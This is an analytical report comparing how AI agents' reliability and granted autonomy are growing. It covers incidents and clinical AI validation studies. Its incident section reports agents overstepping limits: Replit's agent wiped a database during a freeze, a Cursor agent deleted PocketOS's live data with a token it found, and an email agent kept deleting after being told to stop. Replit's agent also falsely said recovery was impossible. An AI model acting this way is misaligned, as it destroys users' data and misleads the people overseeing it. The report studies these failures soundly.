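Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how often users of its coding agent, Claude Code, turn on automatic approval. Judging whether they hand over too many decisions also requires knowing how fast agents have become more reliable.

### Reliability over 24 months

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They gave each model 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark, which involve browsing the web and handling files, and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, in which the agent can change bookings and issue refunds. They ran each agent on every task five times. They then reworded the instructions, simulated technical faults, altered data formats, and prompted the agents for confidence estimates.

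They scored the results for consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. One measure, outcome consistency, is the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of runs in which the agent completed the task. A task scores 1 if the agent succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five, 0.36 if it succeeds in four, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three.

Overall reliability improved only slightly over the 24 months, with moderate gains in customer service and hardly any on the general tasks. Even leading models often failed at tasks they had completed in another run, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents coped well with technical faults, but many did worse when a request was reworded.

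Calibration improved noticeably, meaning the agents' stated confidence came closer to their actual success rate. On the general tasks, though, they got no better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. The newest models broke far fewer customer-service rules, such as the requirement to verify a customer's identity. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

The overall score understates progress when used to estimate damage. It excludes safety, because an average could hide rare but severe violations, so it doesn't reflect the fall in rule-breaking. Outcome consistency also gives full marks for consistent failure. An agent that always completes the same five tasks out of ten and always fails the other five scores 1. If its successor completes each task in four runs out of five, outcome consistency falls to 0.36 even though the failure rate has dropped from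 50% to 20%.

The safety results are less informative about rare, very expensive mistakes. The severity scale counts a severe violation as only four times as bad as a mild one, whereas a deleted database can cost thousands of times as much as a small billing error. The customer-service test also has only 130 standard runs per model, so by the rule of three, a model with no recorded violations could still have a violation rate as high as 2.3%. A language model judged the violations and may have made mistakes.

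Rabanser and colleagues recommend that agents with more autonomy be held to a higher standard of reliability. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks can still help someone who reviews its work, but may be unacceptable when nobody reviews it.

### Time horizons

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, measures how difficult a task an AI agent can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, runs each agent on each task six times, and fits a curve relating the agent's success to human time.

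*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts GPT-4's time horizon at about 4 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026. One of the method's main authors, writing for METR (2026), estimated that time horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the original paper.

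A ten-hour horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people do. The chance of success also varies between tasks at the horizon, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks close to GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, the agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

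Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, writes METR's curve as

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where S(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The longest task on which the agent succeeds with probability q is therefore h × ((1 − q)/q)^(1/β). With β = 1, this is a quarter of h for 80% success and a ninety-ninth of h for 99%.

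| Required success rate | Horizon if β = 1 | Horizon if β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 2.5 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 99% | 6 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 99.9% | 36 seconds | 6 seconds |

The last two rows are extrapolations. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. If one task in a hundred had a faulty scoring program, even a perfect agent would appear to succeed only 99% of the time. METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow at a similar pace because the 50% and 80% trends have been similar, but nobody can yet check this.

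Under the same formula, users can cancel an improvement by assigning longer tasks. With β = 1, an agent with a ten-hour horizon fails at 9.1% of one-hour tasks. Doubling the horizon lowers that to 4.8%. If users then assign two-hour tasks, the failure rate returns to 9.1%, and total damage rises if the longer tasks also have more at stake.

### How far to trust the horizons

The growth rate is better established than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in these times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's horizon. METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure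 horizons above 16 hours.

Increases in the time horizon by the same factor may not represent equal progress either. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long differ little in difficulty for AI, so a jump from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement of how long humans take and used an expert's estimate instead.

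Agents look more consistent in METR's repeated runs than in Rabanser and colleagues' tests. In an analysis Zhao cites, the horizon for succeeding in four runs out of four was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than for a single run. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard and β were 1, it would be 5.3 times shorter. Failures must therefore cluster on particular tasks, which a user can learn to avoid. Some of this consistency probably comes from weak models that fail the same tasks every time.

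Zhao also examined whether an agent's chance of failing in any given minute rises as it gets further into a task. Earlier researchers had inferred from METR's curve that it falls. Zhao proves that the curve alone cannot show this, because a mix of easy and hard tasks of the same length can produce the same shape. Under certain assumptions, repeated runs by five leading models on METR's older task set suggest that the chance rises, but results from the newer set are inconclusive. If it does rise, doubling the length of an unsupervised run more than doubles the risk of failure. Zhao cautions that the pattern could also arise because the time a task takes humans is a poor measure of its difficulty.

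In November 2026, METR published a major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. It adds longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities kept improving exponentially, but models did worse at tasks that require judgement than at coding. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations designed by AI useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A time horizon measured on software tasks may therefore overstate how reliable an agent would be at deciding a benefits claim.

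### Success on real work

OpenAI and Google have published data on tasks their own staff delegate to AI. OpenAI's agents complete 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the companies' data with METR's measure. At 80% success, METR-style estimates of the time horizon for the same models were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Other figures in the article imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The ratios are rough because Naam inferred the METR-style estimates from an index of general ability.

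If both OpenAI figures describe similar work, task length explains only part of the failures. With β = 1, an agent that succeeds on 80% of 12-minute tasks would succeed on only about 21% of three-hour tasks, far below the reported 46%. Short tasks may fail because the agent lacks background knowledge or because the task is impossible, and keeping tasks short would not prevent those failures.

The research group Epoch AI tested six models on its own employees' work. None met the group's standard for employees on any task (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's benchmark index. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. The models also tended to prefer their own output to better human work, which casts doubt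 on using them to check that output.

Success rates on delegated work depend on what people choose to delegate. A researcher who trusts an agent may give it harder problems, and its success rate could then fall even as the agent improves.

### How much autonomy users grant

Anthropic measured autonomy in Claude Code by the length of a turn, the time from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed, but the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between late September 2025 and early January 2026. It then declined somewhat, which Anthropic suggests was partly because the number of users doubled and partly because people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

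The longest turns lengthened smoothly, without jumping at each new model. Anthropic infers that the growth came partly from better models and partly from experienced users gaining trust and attempting more ambitious work. If so, people can hand over more to an agent even if it has not become more reliable.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users who had reached 750. This is a difference between less and more experienced users, not an increase over time. It may overstate how much individuals change, because people who distrust the agent may stop using it before their 750th session.

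Interruptions also increased with experience, from 5% of turns among people with about 10 sessions to around 9% among experienced users. Anthropic interprets this as experienced users monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary, instead of approving each action, but acknowledges that they may also be doing harder tasks, which need more human input. People can interrupt only when they notice a problem, and the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment left most silent faults in place.

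Anthropic also analysed about a million tool calls, the individual actions of agents that customers had built on its models. People were involved in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, probably in part because approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. METR's evidence suggests that agents also fail most on long and difficult tasks. Agents may partly compensate for the lower human involvement by asking questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it.

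The data on stakes are more reassuring. Only 0.8% of the actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard. Few groups of tasks combined high risk with high autonomy. On ten-point scales, retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while sending meeting reminders scored 1.7 and 7.6. Those customers seem to have given agents less freedom where mistakes would do more harm.

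Serious losses are possible despite these averages. In a sample of a million actions, 0.8% is about 8,000 irreversible ones, and the total damage depends on what they were. Claude classified the actions itself and tended to overestimate human involvement. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where people can test the results more easily than in medicine or law.

### The deployment overhang

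Anthropic concludes from these findings that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. Its best evidence comes from its own staff's use of Claude Code. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

Anthropic also contrasts the longest turns, about 42 minutes, with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of nearly five hours. It cautions that the figures are not directly comparable. Adjusting for speed removes much of the gap. If an agent works five times as fast as a person, a 42-minute turn covers 3.5 hours of human work. With a five-hour horizon and β = 1, the agent would succeed at about 59% of tasks of that length.

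Whether there is an overhang therefore depends on the success rate the user needs. A programmer who can test the result and try again may accept 59%. On METR's curve, someone who needs 99% could give the same agent only tasks that take a human up to about three minutes, so delegating ten-minute tasks would already grant it too much autonomy.

Anthropic sells these agents, so it benefits if customers decide they have been too cautious. It also used the findings to argue against rules that would require a person to approve every action. The approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe supports that argument, but the experiments on complacency cast doubt on the alternative, which is to let users watch the agent and interrupt it.

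The overhang claim would be hard to defend if automatic approval led to larger losses than manual approval on similar work. A company could test this by assigning the default setting at random and tracking losses from errors for several months.

### More users, more access and more output

A later report from Anthropic covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. According to the report, the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025, and Claude Code's users spent an average of 20 hours a week with it. These figures suggest that people are delegating more decisions, but they don't show whether each decision has more at stake.

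Newer consumer products provide some evidence that stakes are rising too. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) describes Dots, personal agents that can send email and make purchases through any accounts a user connects. OpenAI launched them in September 2026 for its more expensive subscriptions and opened them to $20-a-month subscribers in December. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports a statement by Meta's chief executive that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts for its rival agent, Muse, within a month and a half. Anthropic counts a sent email as irreversible, so the share of irreversible actions could be higher for these agents than the 0.8% it measured earlier. However, a user can connect an account and still require approval for each purchase.

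By contrast, producing more code with AI did not visibly reduce quality at one software firm. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers whose employer had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. But a constant share of twice as many changes still means twice as many reversals, and the measure misses faults that nobody found.

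### Whether the two rates can be compared

The published figures cannot show whether autonomy or reliability is growing faster. Rabanser and colleagues compared models released over two years, Anthropic tracked turn lengths for a few months in one product, and its approval figures compare users with different amounts of experience. A consistency score and a share of sessions also have no common unit, so a larger percentage rise in one would not mean it was growing faster than the other.

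Researchers could compare the length of the tasks people delegate with agents' time horizons, since both are measured by how long a human would take. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) comes closest to doing this. It reports that the company's researchers were giving agents increasingly complex tasks and that the agents were succeeding more often, which suggests reliability was improving faster than the work was getting harder. But these researchers know the technology unusually well, and people at OpenAI still decide which results to pursue and whether to deploy a system.

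Even this comparison would leave out the cost of failures. If an agent's horizon doubles from 10 to 20 hours while its users' typical task grows from one hour to an hour and a half, the failure rate with β = 1 falls from 9.1% to 7.0%. The expected loss per task still rises if the average failure costs over 30% more than before, which could easily happen once an agent has access to a customer database or a bank account. To track expected losses, companies would have to record how often each agent succeeded, what it had permission to change, and what each mistake cost.

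## Incident reports from agents with power to delete, spend or publish

An agent can destroy a company's data only if it issues a wrong command and its permissions let the command run. The wrong command is a failure of reliability, and the permissions are something somebody chose or overlooked. Readers can learn little about permissions from success rates and time horizons, but a detailed incident report can show both what the agent did and why nothing stopped it.

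### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, spent nine days using Replit's AI agent to build a front-end app for a database of business contacts. The code and the database were both on Replit's platform, according to a Fast Company article quoted in Universidad de Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. Lemkin had told the agent to show him every proposed change before making it, SFist (2025) reported, and he later ordered a freeze on all changes.

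During the freeze, the agent ran a command that developers typically use to update a database's structure. This wiped records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). The agent then falsely told Lemkin that nobody could restore the data. The Stack noted that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that also reversed database changes. Lemkin got his data back. Reports of his loss vary, and 80 Level's headline, *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer*, makes it sound larger and more permanent than it was.

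The agent made at least two errors, and the false answer about recovery could have done more lasting harm than the deletion if Lemkin had given up on recovering the data. But the freeze was only an instruction that the software did not enforce. In a post that NDTV quoted, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible". Replit began to separate development databases from live ones automatically, and according to its current documentation, work in the editor no longer directly changes a published app's data.

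An established software company would rarely let a new programmer experiment on its live database. It would provide a copy and ask a colleague to approve the changes. Lemkin had no easy way to do the same. SaaStr complains in its account that Replit had no planning-only mode, so the agent could do damage even during a discussion.

### PocketOS and the forgotten token

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 April 2026, the date given on the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page. The agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, describes what happened next:

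1. The agent found that some login details did not match, and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.
2. To do so it needed an API token, which works like a password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses.
3. It sent one delete command, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation. The volume held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds.
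4. The backups disappeared along with the volume.

Crane's project rules banned destructive commands that nobody had requested. When he asked why it had made the deletion, the agent replied that it had guessed only the staging copy would be affected.

The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. He restored it, but his customers had no record of recent bookings when renters arrived to collect their cars on Saturday morning. He spent the day helping them rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered everything. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the command had made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps copies at another site. Mallett (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* that the outage lasted 30 hours and that the data was recovered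 two days after the deletion.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether narrower tokens were available. Crane writes that every Railway token could do everything. Abdelwahab replies that some tokens were limited to one project or one environment, but admits that the process for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious. Even a narrower token might not have helped, because the limits Abdelwahab lists restrict where a token works, not what it can do there. A token for managing the live site's web addresses might still have been able to delete the live database.

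A contractor repairing the staging copy could have found the same file, and Railway would have carried out the contractor's command too. Nobody had decided that either should have this power. But a contractor would probably have used Railway's dashboard, as people normally did, and it delayed every deletion by 48 hours so that customers could change their minds. Railway's interface for programs, which agents were starting to use, had no such delay.

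Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the direct route. Like Replit's separation of databases, the delay reduces the loss from a wrong command but doesn't make one less likely. Both companies responded within days, which counts against the view that organisations keep delegating regardless of what happens. But Replit's change protected only Replit's customers, and nine months later an agent deleted a live database on another platform.

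### An email agent that did not wait

On 23 February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her email account. She asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting messages anyway, and carried on when Yue told it to stop. She could not halt it from her phone, so she had to run to the computer it was operating on. This account comes from SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), a blog post that quotes Yue's posts.

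The same arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox. SmarterArticles suggests that Yue's much larger real inbox overfilled the model's working memory, and that the software dropped her instruction when it condensed the earlier conversation. If so, more tests on the small inbox would not have revealed the fault, because it held too little email to fill the model's memory.

People often let human assistants read and delete their email, so giving this access was fairly ordinary. A human assistant would have worked slowly enough for a phone call to prevent most of the damage. Yue had no off switch she could reach. Many email services keep deleted messages for a few weeks, so the lasting loss may have been small.

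When Yue asked whether the agent remembered her instruction, it replied that it did and had violated it. This suggests that the software had not dropped the instruction, although the agent could have picked it up again from her question. The agents in the Replit and PocketOS cases also produced fluent admissions of guilt, and Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked". News coverage emphasized these confessions, but they are weak evidence about causes, much weaker than a log of the commands. A language model writes such text after the event, in response to an accusing question, and the text need not describe what caused the action. Replit's agent was just as fluent when it was wrong about the rollback.

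### The television series that no agent erased

In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had erased the finished edit of a reality series, *The Challenge Sverige*, about five weeks before its premiere. Unnamed sources told the paper that the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to its server (Gil 2026, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*). The broadcaster, TV4, at first confirmed only a technical breakdown and knew nothing about an AI agent (Örn 2026, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*).

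TV4 then investigated and found that a person had deleted the series by mistake, that no AI was involved, and that a backup had failed. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports these findings and quotes TV4's programme director, who said the raw footage had survived. Editors have to cut the series again, and it will now be broadcast in 2027. A broadcaster might prefer not to blame a supplier's technology, but a named executive describing an investigation is better evidence than anonymous sources. This case should therefore not count as an agent failure.

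The original story still persists. *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) gives TV4's explanation under the headline but blames an AI agent in the article itself. The case also shows that people can destroy data without AI. An ordinary human mistake was expensive because the person had access to the only finished copy and the backup was broken.

### Anthropic's disclosures

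In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites. It described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could control the risk. In this case the models' own developer reduced what they were allowed to do in response to evidence, but only after they had acted on other people's sites.

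According to TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' live systems during tests, one of several such disclosures by AI developers that summer. Anthropic later judged the models' behaviour to be misaligned, so these cybersecurity incidents are not evidence about plain mistakes.

### How often agents exceed their authority

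Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, tested how often agents do things their users have not authorised. They turned 44 real cases into 286 tasks in a simulated environment. For each task, they specified the user's instruction, what counted as completing it, and which actions would exceed the agent's authority. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult an online forum. One agent run on this task posted sensitive code on the forum under the user's name and then reported the correct fix, so a test of task success alone would have counted this run as a full success.

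They ran four models on every task, at two levels of reasoning effort and in three software frameworks, 6,864 runs in total. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs, with a range of 10.5% to 26.6% across combinations of model, effort and framework.

| Runs compared | Exceeded authority | Compared with | Exceeded authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low reasoning effort | 19.3% | High reasoning effort | 19.1% |
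| Forbidden action does direct harm | 17.9% | No direct harm | 20.8% |
| Ordinary pressures of the task | 23.5% | Malicious hidden instructions | 17.6% |
| Agent consulted the user before finishing | 14.0% | Agent did not consult the user | 21.6% |

The comparison between harmful and harmless actions matters most for expected loss. Lijo's model worker checks more carefully when an error would be expensive. Overall, these agents showed no clear sign of similar caution, since the small difference in how often they exceeded their authority could be due to chance (p = 0.12). One of the four models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, exceeded its authority significantly less often when the action was harmful. If agents are no more careful when the stakes are higher, any extra care has to come from people or from limits on the agents' permissions.

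Combinations that completed more tasks were no better or worse at staying within their authority, so capability and restraint seem to be separate. The study compared current models with one another, not with older ones, so it cannot show whether agents are improving. Rabanser and colleagues did find improvement when they counted broken customer-service rules.

Agents that consulted the user exceeded their authority less often, even after the researchers adjusted for model, framework, effort and type of task. This doesn't prove that consulting the user prevented mistakes, because an agent may ask more often when the limits are easier to see. The simulated user also answered every question promptly and never approved a forbidden action, unlike a person with approval fatigue.

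The 19.2% is not an error rate for everyday use, because Zhang and colleagues built their tasks from situations in which agents had already gone too far, and deliberately left the forbidden action possible. Many of the same attempts would fail with a properly limited token. But the researchers looked only for forbidden actions they had listed in advance, so they may have missed others, and their five-minute tasks left little time for errors to build up.

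### Collections without a denominator

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* describes 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells products that protect companies from this kind of damage, so it has a commercial reason to find many cases. Even a disinterested collector would have trouble using such a list to show that agents were becoming more dangerous. The number of reports is

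N × p × r,

where N and p are the number of decisions and the chance of an error, as before, and r is the share of errors that somebody reports. A rise in any of the three produces more reports.

Suppose agents carry out one million database tasks in a year and destroy ten databases, and the owners report five of these losses. The next year, agents carry out ten million tasks and destroy 40 databases, and the owners report 30. Reports have risen sixfold, although the error rate has fallen by 60%. Total losses have risen fourfold if each database is worth the same. A researcher would need to know the number of tasks to detect the falling error rate. Measuring total damage doesn't require that number, but it does require a complete list of failures and the cost of each. Incident collections usually have neither.

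The reporting rate r probably changes a great deal. Crane's post about PocketOS had 6.5 million views, according to Notebookcheck, and such publicity encourages other victims to come forward and journalists to look for similar stories. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page lists the Replit case as number 1152, and PocketOS is number 1469. If the numbers run in order, editors added about 300 incidents between the two, but these cover every kind of AI system, and the count depends on how much work the editors do as well as how many incidents occur.

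Incident collections can also misstate the damage. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in an official incident monitor, lists "significant data loss" in an AI-written summary. Railway recovered all the data, so someone adding up losses from the monitor would count a temporary outage as permanent data loss.

Silent failures have the opposite effect, because they may never reach an incident collection. People notice a deleted database within minutes but may miss a wrong figure in a customer's account. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and found 4,367 that described an agent handling a delegated task in a way the user had not expected. That is 2.7% of posts, not of tasks, and the researchers used the posts only to learn what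 kinds of failure occur. They also surveyed 73 experienced users, who rated the most severe failures as the hardest to notice.

Companies that host agents' work could supply much of the missing information. Because Railway delays deletions by 48 hours, it can record every deletion that a customer reverses. Dividing the reversals by all deletions would give a rough error rate, which Railway could compare between agents and people. It would first have to tell the two apart, because it handled the PocketOS command as it would have handled a person's. The rate would miss any error that nobody noticed within 48 hours, but Railway could track it from one model to the next.

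## Validation studies of clinical AI tools already in use

Hospital records cover every patient, unlike incident collections, so researchers can use them to calculate how often a clinical AI tool was right. The most useful of these studies are external validations, which test a tool on patients and hospitals that its developer did not use to build it. Accuracy may fall in these tests because the patients have different illnesses, staff record information differently, or the tool learned a pattern peculiar to the original hospitals.

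### Three measures of accuracy

Suppose a tool scores five patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The two who have sepsis score 8 and 4, and the other three score 6, 3 and 1. If the tool sends an alert at a score of 4 or more, it flags three patients. Its sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases it flags, is 100%. Its positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, is 67%. Raising the threshold to 7 leaves one alert, which is correct, so the positive predictive value rises to 100% but sensitivity drops to 50%.

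The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. It does not depend on the threshold. The example has six pairs of one patient with sepsis and one without, and the patient with sepsis scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect tool would have an AUC of 1.

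When a condition is rare, a tool with a high AUC can still produce mostly false alarms. If the example had 300 patients without sepsis, with 100 at each of the scores 6, 3 and 1, the AUC would still be 0.83. A threshold of 4 would then produce 102 alerts, only two of them correct.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems supplies electronic health records to more than half of US hospitals and health systems. In 2018 it released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Epic built the model on data from over 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation. By 2021, 170 customers representing hundreds of hospitals used it, Fierce Healthcare reported. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 in its documents.

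In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) published what they described as the first independent test of the model. They examined 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospitals in 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63. At the hospital's chosen threshold, it sent alerts for 18% of hospitalisations but missed 67% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. It flagged 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not treated promptly, but staff would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients to find each of them.

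Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures comes from how each side defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores recorded after the clinician intervened. Singh accepts that Epic's analysis is not wrong by its own definition, but thinks that definition is of little use to patients.

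In a later University of Michigan study of 77,000 patients, the model's measured performance depended heavily on which scores were counted. Its AUC was 0.87 with scores from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 with only those from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 with only those from before anyone ordered a blood culture, according to the university's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). The model seems to have relied partly on signs that a doctor already suspected sepsis, so a hospital that looked only at the 0.87 figure would have overestimated the model's ability to give early warning.

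Results at other hospitals varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports external AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83, the top of Epic's range. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. Alerts also jumped at 24 hospitals when the COVID-19 pandemic began, even though there were fewer patients, according to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*.

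### Epic's reply and the second version

Epic replied that the researchers had ignored the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It also said that Michigan's threshold was low and better suited to a rapid response team than to ward staff. But the choice of threshold doesn't affect the AUC, which covers every threshold, and with a higher one the model would have missed even more than 67% of cases. Epic also denied that the model was secret, saying customers could see its formula and accuracy figures. It told TechTarget that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed.

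In August 2022 Epic released a new version of its sepsis model, which it had begun developing in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022) reports that Epic replaced its definition of sepsis with the international consensus definition, Sepsis-3. Epic also began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own data before using it, according to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*. Both changes address criticisms from outside researchers.

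Two large studies then tested the second version. Wong, Currey and colleagues (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026) ran both versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems that had already started using the new one. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, 2026) tested it on 198,494 encounters at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts before the hospitals decided whether to use it. The software calculated scores for real patients, but clinicians never saw them.

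| Test | Version | AUC | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's own figures | 1 | 0.76–0.83 | – |
| Wong, Otles and colleagues | 1 | 0.63 | 12% at 33% sensitivity |
| Wong, Currey and colleagues | 1 | 0.65–0.84 | 7–14% at 60% sensitivity |
| Wong, Currey and colleagues | 2 | 0.82–0.92 | 13–26% at 60% sensitivity |
| Dutta and colleagues | 2 | 0.85–0.94 | 11% at 82% sensitivity |

The second version was better at all four health systems, and it kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. False alarms remained common, and staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would develop within the next 12 hours. The threshold needed for 60% sensitivity ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a threshold copied from another hospital could perform badly. The model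 also gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases.

The older tool remained in use despite better evidence. In August 2025, four years after the first Michigan study, more than 100 organisations still used the first version, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second.

### A randomised test of the alerts

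Accuracy alone cannot show whether patients do better, because staff may ignore a good alert or make good use of a mediocre one. The MetroHealth hospital system in Cleveland tested whether Epic's sepsis warnings helped patients in its emergency department. It randomly assigned patients to care with the warnings either shown to staff or silenced, according to ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*. The warnings also went to a pharmacist.

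*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports that the typical wait for antibiotics fell from 3.0 hours to 2.3 among 598 patients with sepsis. Over 28 days, the median patient spent 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 in the other group. MetroHealth ended the trial early because the results were good, which tends to exaggerate an effect, and the pharmacist may account for some of the improvement. The trial is still better evidence about patients than any AUC, and it favours using the tool. In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, Epic also cited customers' reports of a 20.6% fall in sepsis deaths, but a company's summary of its customers' results is much weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

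### Evidence behind authorised devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised over 1,200 AI-enabled medical devices by July 2025, according to TechTarget. Nearly all came through the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer must show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale but does not have to test it prospectively on people.

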